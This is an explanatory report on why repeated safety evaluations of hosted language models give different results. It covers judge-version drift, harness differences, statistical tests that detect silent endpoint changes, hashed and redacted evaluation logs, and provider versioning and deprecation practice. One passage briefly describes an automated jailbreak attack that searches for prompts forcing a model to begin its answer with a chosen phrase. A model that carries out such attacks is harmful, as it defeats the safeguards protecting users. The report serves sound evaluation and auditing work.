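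Pozzobon and colleagues also re-scored the saved responses of 37 models on Stanford's HELM benchmark, which was less than six months old. The share of responses rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, some only because others had moved past them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its responses were the same. The team could show this only because HELM had kept the responses. They also warn against a practice they found in published work, where researchers scored new responses with the current service but reused old scores for the prompts. This made models look less toxic than consistent scoring would have.

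Changes between versions of a language-model judge can be much larger. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, review 183 randomly chosen conference submissions. Opus 4.6 put 62% of them on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. Chance can't explain this, since rerunning either version on 24 papers moved only one between accept and reject. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't close the gap. In that test, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

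The two versions still agreed fairly well on which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 on a set of 57. A new judge may therefore preserve a ranking of models even though none of its percentages can be compared with the old ones. But the ranking can also change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of research proposals, 59% of the selected top 30% changed. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, leaving little basis for ranking them.

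Both studies are about judging research, and a judge that only labels outputs as harmful or not may well be more consistent. But the size of the variation they found is still a good reason to re-score the same saved outputs before drawing conclusions about the target model.

Treating 13.6% as a correction of 12.0% would also be a mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases as judges on four datasets. Among the Qwen3 judges, only the step from the smallest model to the next brought a robust improvement, and no MiniMax release robustly improved on the one before it.

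Somebody has to read the responses to find out which judge is right. Guo recommends re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items whenever a judge changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this method to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system under test. In the invented example, the original evaluator could label 100 of the responses by hand and include the labelled responses in the artifact. If a later judge agrees with those labels much less often than the first one did, the judge has changed for the worse.

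In *Who Drifted*, a content filter kept the hosted judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 responses in one dataset. Those were responses to ordinary requests. A provider's filter could block many more of the 60 harmful responses in a safety evaluation. If the harness counted the blocked responses as harmless, the re-scored rate of harmful responses would be too low.

### Small differences between harnesses

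A second team that rebuilds the harness from a paper's description can change the result without noticing. Beyer and colleagues describe an automated attack that searches for a prompt to make a model begin its response with a particular phrase. One version of the software didn't allow for an invisible whitespace token that should come at the start of a Llama 2 response, which lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. Printed responses often don't show such characters, so comparing the text by eye wouldn't have revealed the cause.

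The number of attempts can also change the result. Some attacks try many prompts and count a success if the judge flags any response as harmful, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and an attack makes 60 attempts per request. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, even for a model that never gives a harmful response. With only 10 attempts, the same model and judge would produce a success rate of about 18%. Beyer and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report these attacks separately from others and check the successes by hand.

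A second team can avoid most of these differences by running the original harness from the artifact. If it must use its own harness, it can build the 500 requests without sending them and compare them with the saved request bodies.

### Comparing samples of text

After accounting for the judge, the harness and any error in the original, the team still has to work out whether the difference comes from chance or a change at the endpoint. Headline numbers are a poor way to tell because they reduce each response to one label. More sensitive tests compare an endpoint's raw output at two different times.

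Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of text. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, at a temperature of 1. The similarity of two responses to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text). For each prompt, the auditor works out the average similarity within the old sample, within the new sample and between the two, and calculates

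(within old) + (within new) − 2 × (between).

If old responses match one another in 20 positions on average, new ones also match in 20, and an old and a new one match in 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the three averages should be about the same, so the result should be close to zero. The auditor averages this result over the prompts. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the old and new responses together many times and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

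In simulations, the test detected changes such as compression or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Counting matches by position is crude, since one extra word at the start can misalign everything after it. In principle, two different systems can score zero.

Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1, but that adds up for anyone monitoring an endpoint every hour.

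### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities for the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes by sending the prompt "x" and requesting a one-token response. The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the auditor repeats the request and averages each token's values.

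The test statistic is the average absolute difference between each token's old and new averages. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00, and now have −0.52, −1.17 and −3.40. The differences are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, so the statistic is their average, 0.15. The auditor again finds the p-value by shuffling the two samples.

A probability contains far more information than a single sampled token, so this test can be cheaper and more sensitive. On altered copies of five small models, it could detect a change as small as one step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for getting one response an hour to each of the 25 prompts in a Model Equality Test.

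The test's main drawback is that most APIs don't return the log probabilities it needs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter (23%). Access can also disappear. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own API still did. The test would also miss a change that affects only later parts of a response, and it can't tell new weights from new hardware.

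### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

A third method needs only the text. At a temperature close to zero, a model gives almost the same first token every time, unless two tokens are nearly tied. If one token's score is ahead of the other's by *δ* and the temperature is *T*, the software picks it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*δ*/*T*)).

With *T* = 0.01, a tie gives the token a 50% probability. If a small change to the model moves *δ* from 0 to 0.02, that probability rises to 88%. But if the token was already ahead by 0.5, its probability stays at practically 100% and the same change doesn't show in the output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call the prompts with ties "border inputs" and their method B3IT.

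To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then picks five of these prompts, collects 50 responses to each as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times. For each prompt, the auditor computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. The statistic is the average of this distance over the five prompts.

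Suppose a prompt originally gave "Hello" and "Hi" 25 times each. If three new responses are all "Hi", the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. This result means little by itself, because an unchanged endpoint would give three identical responses a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

Checking every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method cost $67 a year for about the same performance. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible token there is not the first one the model generated. Border inputs also tend to be specific to one model, so the auditor may have to find new ones after a large change.

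### How often do endpoints change?

The largest of these field studies used log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. With this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

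Over 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, endpoints averaged 0.86 detected changes a year. Someone who repeats an evaluation eighteen months later can therefore expect about one detectable change in the meantime, but the rate varied widely between providers. The 14 Fireworks endpoints averaged 2.2 changes a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had no flagged changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. The rule ignores small shifts, so it may have missed some changes at OpenAI.

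Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so choosing an open model doesn't guarantee stability if another company runs it. There was no independent record to check the suspected changes against. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 probably don't matter to users. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

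A smaller study used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight. One of the eight is confirmed, because the hosting company, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a 14-billion-parameter model from a different generation.

### What a stored probe set adds

All these tests compare new output with old output, so someone must have saved the old output. The 500 frozen responses in the invented example aren't enough for a Model Equality Test, because they include only one response per request and the calculation needs the similarity between several old responses to the same prompt.

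An evaluator can solve this by sending a set of probes during the original run and storing the results in the artifact. Sending 25 of the harmful requests ten times each would take 250 extra calls. If the API returns log probabilities, the evaluator can add a few dozen one-token requests for less than a cent. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, with 800 very short requests per measurement. These prompts are convenient to store because, unlike border inputs, they don't have to be rediscovered for each model or after each change.

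It's worth sending the probes at both the start and the end of the run. If the two sets of responses differ, the endpoint was unstable during the evaluation, and a difference six months later would mean much less. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues reported detecting a change in nearly every measurement of one company's copy of the model Kimi K2, but none in the copy run by the model's developer.

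A later reader who can still reach the endpoint sends the same probes with the same settings and compares the outcome with the new headline number:

| Probes | Headline number | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No difference found | Similar | The original result probably still describes the endpoint |
| No difference found | Different | Chance, the judge or the harness is a more likely cause than the target model |
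| Different | Similar | Something changed at the endpoint, but there is no sign that it affected this result |
| Different | Different | A change at the endpoint may be the cause, but the probes alone don't prove it |

The probes show that something changed between two dates, but not when. Public monitoring can narrow this down. Leshin and colleagues publish a continuous record of the endpoints they track, so a reader may be able to check whether one of them changed between two runs, even if the evaluator stored no probes.

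A detected change often has nothing to do with safety. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems (*R*² = 0.392). A test that can detect a single training step will also detect many changes too small to turn a refusal into a harmful response.

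The opposite mistake, missing a real change, is more serious for a safety evaluation. If a provider adds a filter that blocks questions about poisons, the rate of harmful responses may fall by half, but the response to the letter "x" will stay the same. Harmless probes can't detect a change that only harmful requests trigger, so the 25 repeated prompts should come from the evaluation's own 500, even though the judge's labels for them will be less sensitive to changes than the raw text.

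## What can be checked when prompts and responses cannot be published?

Somebody has to read the responses to catch a judge's mistakes, but safety evaluators often can't publish them. Some of the 60 harmful responses in the invented example might contain instructions that work. Publishing the 500 requests could also spoil the test, because developers collect training data from the web, and a model that has seen the requests may refuse them without being any safer in general. Other logs contain personal data, especially when the prompts come from real conversations.

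Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared the terms companies give outside evaluators. Evaluators who test OpenAI's models before release sign a non-disclosure agreement and need approval to publish, although they can publish tests of the released model freely. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that may lead to redactions. A report produced under such terms should state them so that readers know who could remove material.

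### Redacted logs

An evaluator can replace the sensitive text in each call record with a marker and publish the rest. In the invented example, this would leave the request IDs, times, served-model strings, stop reasons and 500 verdicts. A reviewer can use these to recount the 60 harmful labels, look for missing calls and compare the labels with those from a later run. But the reviewer can't re-score the responses or tell whether the judge was right. If the evaluator also publishes each request's topic, a reviewer can see whether the harmful responses are mostly about, say, malware.

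Evaluators should list what they redacted. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does this for each part of its release. It removes local file paths, provider configuration, traces of authentication and details of the researchers' computers. Reviewers don't need most of this, but provider configuration may include both access keys and settings that affected the result. Evaluators of hosted models should remove the keys and keep the settings.

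Redacting a copy and keeping the original is safest, because redaction changes a file's checksum and may remove something a later reviewer needs. The manifest can list both versions. *harbor-hf*, a tool for running benchmarks, publishes cleaned-up tables of results and keeps the complete sessions in private storage. However, according to Hugging Face's *harbor-hf* page, it redacts the records before archiving them, so even the private copy may lack some of the original text.

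### Encrypted logs

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes its full logs online in encrypted form, with a script that anyone can use to decrypt them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks from nine benchmarks. These attempts cost about $40,000, and their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The *HAL* website now lists 26,597 attempts.

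The encryption is meant to stop automated scrapers from collecting the logs and adding the test items to training data. A person can still read the logs, and a developer who wanted to train on the test could still do so. The encryption therefore suits ordinary benchmark tasks, but not weapons instructions or personal data.

Because the logs are complete, outsiders can check much more than the scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search some of them for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the correct answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. They also excluded the results of one agent for a customer-service benchmark after discovering real test items among its worked examples. From redacted logs with verdicts, outsiders could have learned only that these agents had answered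 correctly.

An evaluator can also delay publication until the test is no longer in use. Outsiders can then check the old results in full, but they may have to wait years. *ClawProBench* recommends holding some scenarios back for later versions of its leaderboard and retiring any that leak.

### Access for vetted reviewers

If the records are too dangerous to publish at all, the evaluator can show them to a few people in confidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several AI developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. The public benefits only if it learns what those organisations saw and concluded.

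*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, which cover details such as the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test items and how the developer checked an automatic grader.

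Under STREAM, a developer doesn't lose points for leaving out sensitive details if its report confirms that an independent party received them and includes a statement from that party. The report should also include at least one test item with an answer, which the developer may redact heavily. In a sample that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, the task is to give a protocol for modifying a pathogen. Markers replace the pathogen's name and most of the answer, including four steps of about 600 words and three containment procedures of about 450 words. A reader can still see what kind of task it was and how much detail the model gave. The sample also lists the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile, which means it isn't unusually hard or easy.

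The value of the outside party's statement depends on what that party checked. If an institute confirms only that it received the 500 records in the invented example, readers learn only that the records exist. If it recounted the labels and read the 60 harmful responses, its statement is evidence for the 12.0% figure. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks.

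### A checksum now, the contents later

An evaluator who expects to publish records later can publish their checksums now. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious security flaws in widely used software. Many of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published 15 SHA-3 hashes of its reports and the code that exploited the flaws, and promised to release those documents when it made the flaws public.

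Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, since "they could be empty". Readers can rule out empty files, because all empty files have the same hash and none of the 15 matches it. But until Anthropic releases the files, they could contain anything else.

Anthropic later set up a public ledger for such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry is the hash of a fixed-format JSON record containing the flaw's description, its location in the code and Claude's severity rating. At first, readers see only the hash and a date. When the disclosure period ends, they can download the record, hash it and compare the result with the ledger. If Claude rated a flaw critical and the software's maintainers later called it minor, Anthropic can't change Claude's original rating without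 detection.

The ledger also shows what this method leaves to the evaluator:

- **The date.** Anthropic (2026) takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date on which anyone computed or listed the hash. An outside timestamp would fix this.
- **The reveal.** The security company VulnCheck reported in June 2026 that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn entries after an August update. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date, and can't tell what was wrong with it.
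- **The totals.** Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Matching hashes can't explain such a gap.
- **The selection.** The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, most of which outside firms hadn't reviewed.

The choice of examples matters most for a claim about what a model can do. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls Anthropic's published examples "anecdotes" and reports that another company, Aisle, replicated many of them with smaller public models. Even if matching hashes show that the model found those flaws, they don't show how often it failed or whether a weaker model would have done as well. A safety evaluator can avoid part of this problem by hashing all 500 records before choosing which to discuss.

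### Why a hash needs a salt

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark built from the logs of AI agents, suggests replacing sensitive text with a hashed version where appropriate. As with the hashed labels discussed earlier, hashing doesn't hide text that someone can guess. Anyone with a list of 100,000 chemical names can hash them all on a laptop in about a second and look for a match. The same method can recover phone numbers and common refusals such as "I can't help with that."

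The remedy is a secret random value like the nonce mentioned earlier, usually called a salt. If *rᵢ* is response *i* and *sᵢ* is its salt, the evaluator publishes

*hᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ* ‖ *rᵢ*).

Someone who guesses the response correctly still can't confirm the guess without the salt. A salt of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. To reveal the response later, the evaluator publishes it with its salt. The salt doesn't make cheating easier, because the evaluator would still have to find a different response and salt with the same hash.

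Each record needs its own salt. If all 500 records shared one salt, identical refusals would have identical hashes, and revealing one record would expose the salt for the other 499. All the salts should be the same length, so that nobody can dispute where the salt ends and the response begins. An evaluator who loses a salt can no longer prove what the record contained.

Anthropic doesn't list a salt among the fields in its ledger records. That is probably safe, because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word.

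### A spot check of 500 records

Salted hashes also let an auditor check a sample of the records while the rest stay private. In the invented example, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator salts and hashes each record, including the judge's raw reply, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The evaluator publishes the tree's root with an outside timestamp, along with the 500 verdicts.
2. The auditor picks records at random. This has to happen after step 1, or the evaluator could alter only the records that the auditor won't see. A public source of random numbers lets outsiders confirm that the choice was fair.
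3. The evaluator shows the auditor those records under confidentiality, with their salts and the nine sibling hashes that connect each one to the root.
4. The auditor recomputes the root from each record and compares the record with the published verdict.

If the evaluator refuses to show a record, the auditor should count it as altered. Otherwise, the evaluator could withhold any embarrassing record by claiming it is too dangerous to share.

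If a share *a* of the records is altered and the auditor draws *k* of them, the chance of drawing at least one altered record is about 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ:

| Share of records altered | 25 draws | 59 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 3% | 53% | 83% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% |

The formula assumes a very large set of records. With 500 records and no repeated draws, the chances in the 5% row rise slightly, to 73% and 96%.

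Spot checks detect widespread changes well but often miss changes to only a few records. Changing 15 of the harmful labels would lower the headline number to 9.0% while altering just 3% of the records. The auditor would need to draw 90 records for a 95% chance of including at least one of those 15. If the evaluator altered a single record, a sample of 59 would include it only 11.8% of the time.

If 59 sampled records all pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 500, or 25 records, are altered. But 25 wrong labels could still move the 12.0% to anywhere between 7.0% and 17.0%. A spot check is therefore better for deterring large-scale tampering than for confirming an exact figure.

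### Recognising an altered record

These probabilities also assume that the auditor recognises an altered record on seeing it. That takes different evidence for different changes:

| What the evaluator changed | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| A record, after publishing the root | The salt, the sibling hashes and the original root |
| The published verdict, but not the sealed record | The sealed record |
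| The judge's label, before sealing the record | The judge's raw reply or, if the evaluator edited that too, a fresh reading of the response |
| The response itself, before sealing the record | A copy or signature that the evaluator couldn't edit |

The Merkle root doesn't reveal either of the last two changes. If an auditor can recognise only half of the alterations, the chance of finding one is the same as if half as many records had been altered. With 5% of the records altered, that chance falls to about 47% for 25 draws and 78% for 59.

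### When the provider keeps no copy

Outside evaluators often want the provider not to keep the responses, which removes the obvious source of an independent copy. Under a zero-data-retention arrangement, the provider doesn't store requests or responses after answering. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as saying that external evaluations use this arrangement. OpenAI offers it on request where technically feasible, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai say that they neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit not to store or analyse this material without the evaluator's permission.

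Evaluators have good reason to want the provider not to keep the 500 requests. The provider could train its next model to refuse them, or add a filter that recognises them, and the test would then be a poor measure of how the model handles other harmful requests.

However, nobody can settle a dispute from the provider's records. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example worked under these terms and Google doubts that its model wrote one of the 60 harmful responses. The evaluator can show that the response matches the published root, but not that Google's servers sent it. Google can't show otherwise, and the response identifier in the call record can't be used to find the response in Google's records. Some evaluators agree to give Google DeepMind their prompts and the model's responses so that it can assess risks, but that copy comes from the evaluator and would contain any changes the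 evaluator had made.

Providers could avoid this trade-off by signing each response, as Guan proposes, and then deleting their own copy. An auditor could then check the signatures on the 59 records, even though only the evaluator would still have the text.

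## Who should keep these records, and what do venues and laws require?

An evaluator can save every request and response but can't see what the provider changes between runs. The provider can see its own changes, but under a zero-data-retention arrangement it keeps none of the text. Researchers have made three proposals for filling these gaps, and each gives most of the work to a different party:

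| Proposal | Who does most of the work | What it would produce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-audit artifacts | Authors of papers | Stored probes, a provenance record and a script that reruns the probes | Extra calls and some programming |
| Version identifiers, changelogs and longer notice | Providers | A public record of which version answered and when it changed | Disclosure work, and computing capacity for old models |
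| Re-audits after model changes | Regulators and companies that use the models | Audits that keep up with the model in use | Repeated testing |

### What authors would attach to a paper

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* is a position paper from ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It argues that ICML should require a "drift-audit artifact" for any paper whose main claims rely materially on a hosted model. The artifact would have three parts:

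- **Probes** that test properties which should stay the same. For example, they could check that a response still has the required format, that the model still calls the right tool, or that it still refuses a particular request.
- **Provenance metadata** in a form that software can read.
- **A rerun script** that sends the probes again after publication and describes what has changed, at a limited cost.

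These probes are cruder than the statistical comparisons of text described earlier, but their results are easier to interpret. If a model answers a request it used to refuse, that matters directly to a safety evaluation.

The evaluator has to choose the probes carefully. Suppose the artifact for the invented example contains 20 requests, each of which the model refuses 98% of the time. Even if nothing changes, the chance that it answers at least one in a rerun is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The evaluator should run the probes several times before publication and report how often they fail on an unchanged endpoint.

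A rerun script can stop working while the model is still available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. A script that sets the temperature to zero may now need an older API version, so the metadata should include the version the evaluator used.

It's also safer to store the artifact somewhere the provider doesn't control. OpenAI made its hosted evaluation dashboard read-only and scheduled it for shutdown on 30 November 2026, with about six months' notice. An evaluator who kept the only copy of a result there would have to move it before that date.

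The position paper predicts that these artifacts would make replications more stable and help researchers find out sooner why a result no longer reproduces. Both predictions can be tested only if a venue adopts the requirement. The paper also says that authors' work would be easier if providers versioned their models' behaviour and published machine-readable changelogs.

### What providers publish now

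*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, also from ICML 2026, examined the public documentation of 13 providers. Seven develop models and six host them. The study's chain-of-custody criterion requires a provider to publish three things:

1. the version that it evaluated
2. an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that is answering
3. a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the claims of the old one

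None of the 13 met the criterion in full. The third item matters because the first two may not reveal a new safety filter. A reader could match the version names and still not know whether the old safety result applies.

The study also reports four limited tests of deployed systems. The first examined responses that steer the user towards safety without refusing, which an evaluator who counts only refusals would miss. The second compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, the third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth sent prompts with deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the researchers couldn't cleanly attribute the variation to a cause because no public information links the deployed system to a specific evaluated version.

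Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reached a similar conclusion about nine developers and seven hosting companies. The two samples probably overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Abraham and Bucknall scored each developer on up to 29 questions, and their counts show where the records run out:

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
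| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to pin a fixed version | 5 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| Lists which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact evaluated version in a safety report | 1 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 |

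Most of these companies publish safety results, so the problem is mainly that the results aren't linked to the model customers use. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't match those scores to the dated names customers call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI scheduled that snapshot for shutdown on 11 December 2026, after which outsiders can't test it to make an informed guess about whether the scores describe it.

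Anthropic is the one developer that names the evaluated version. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but another team testing the released model shouldn't expect to get the same numbers.

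One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence for each score without rescoring. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score shows only that they found no public evidence of a practice, so a developer with excellent internal records may still score zero.

Some hosting companies already provide more detail. Of the seven hosts in the sample, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the obstacle is not technical. Replicate's hash is a much better reference than a name, but a customer who can't download the contents still has to trust that Replicate is running the version the hash identifies.

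In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, the blogger timotheechauvin asks providers to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure, however small, so that users can check whether it affects them. The blogger also asks providers to return log probabilities, at least for models that nobody would need to steal.

### How long a model stays available

Notice of a retirement gives other teams a last chance to repeat an evaluation. Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The promised notice for generally available models ranged from none to six months. The table adds one more recent case, from Anthropic's current page:

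| Company | Promised minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date published |
| Google | None | gemini-3.7-flash: redirected on the day of the announcement |

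OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no explanation for the shorter period. The same announcement covered two dated snapshots of GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both models. OpenAI often keeps to its policy, as when it announced the shutdown of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 exactly six months ahead.

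Google's shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview may be a third case. Facchini lists a minimum of two weeks' notice for Google's preview models, but Google announced this shutdown in its changelog on 26 February 2026 and carried it out on 9 March, 11 days later. Google may not have had the two-week policy yet. For stable models, Google promises "advance notice" in *Gemini deprecations* without saying how much.

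Providers can also change these promises. In an older copy of its policy page, *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice (with a footnote) and a guaranteed availability date at least a year after launch. It now promises 60 days' notice and describes its retirement dates as tentative. Facchini reports that the 60-day promise appears in Anthropic's documentation but not in its commercial terms, and that Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability.

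A model can also become unavailable to a second team without being retired. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Anyone else could no longer check published results for those models, although Google said it was still serving the models and hadn't deprecated them.

To plan for a model's retirement, evaluators could have their harness save the optional shutdown-date field from OpenAI's list of models with each run. A retired model may also remain available on another service. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. But a run there would test a different service. Microsoft's Azure, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

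### Audits that follow the model

Companies and regulators often rely on a result long after the test. Facchini cites New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. The result counts as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period in Facchini's review.

Facchini recommends that regulators tie re-audits to model changes rather than a fixed schedule. Providers would have to announce those changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model version in every response. Contracts could include notice and stability clauses, which would be harder to change than a web page.

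Facchini suggests that companies using the models run a new audit after a deprecation notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. The first two are workable triggers, but Ristea and Mavroudis saw OpenAI's fingerprints change so often that the third would prompt audits constantly. A company would need a quick test to decide which fingerprint changes deserve a full audit.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such a test for researchers who use models to label data. They would keep a fixed set of items with known properties and rerun it whenever the provider, version or settings change, with further checks perhaps every quarter. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies set a pass mark for each category of risk, because an overall score can hide a decline in one category. A model that got better at refusing requests about malware but worse at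 refusing those about poisons could still score 12.0% overall.

Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes:

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter or routing rule | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

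They give numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

Facchini also suggests auditing a class of models, such as all successive models from one provider. The idea comes from the venture-capital experiment, in which every model favoured founders from elite universities but the size of the effect varied. An audit of a class could therefore support a claim that still holds after any one model is retired. It would be less useful to the ministry that wants to cite the 12.0%, because a finding about the class doesn't give the current model's rate.

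### What existing rules require

ICML had no such requirement when the position paper called for one. According to the paper, no venue-aligned standard for drift-audit artifacts is widely used yet. Authors who publish call records or probes mostly do so by choice. Some conferences award badges for reusable artifacts, but these can soon be out of date.

The official guidance is also voluntary. Evaluators are not required to follow either the international network's advice on logging or NIST's draft guidelines on automated benchmark evaluations.

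The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires developers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. They say it also requires risk assessments and ongoing auditing for models that pose systemic risks or serve high-risk uses. Facchini reads Article 72 as requiring a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to monitor that system throughout its life. The provider still controls the underlying model, and Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to it. The company can therefore be legally required to monitor a system without being entitled to know when the underlying model has changed.

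The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. Abraham and Bucknall criticize the AI Act and the code for often referring to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider has to disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt or safety filter needs little or no training but can change how often harmful requests succeed.

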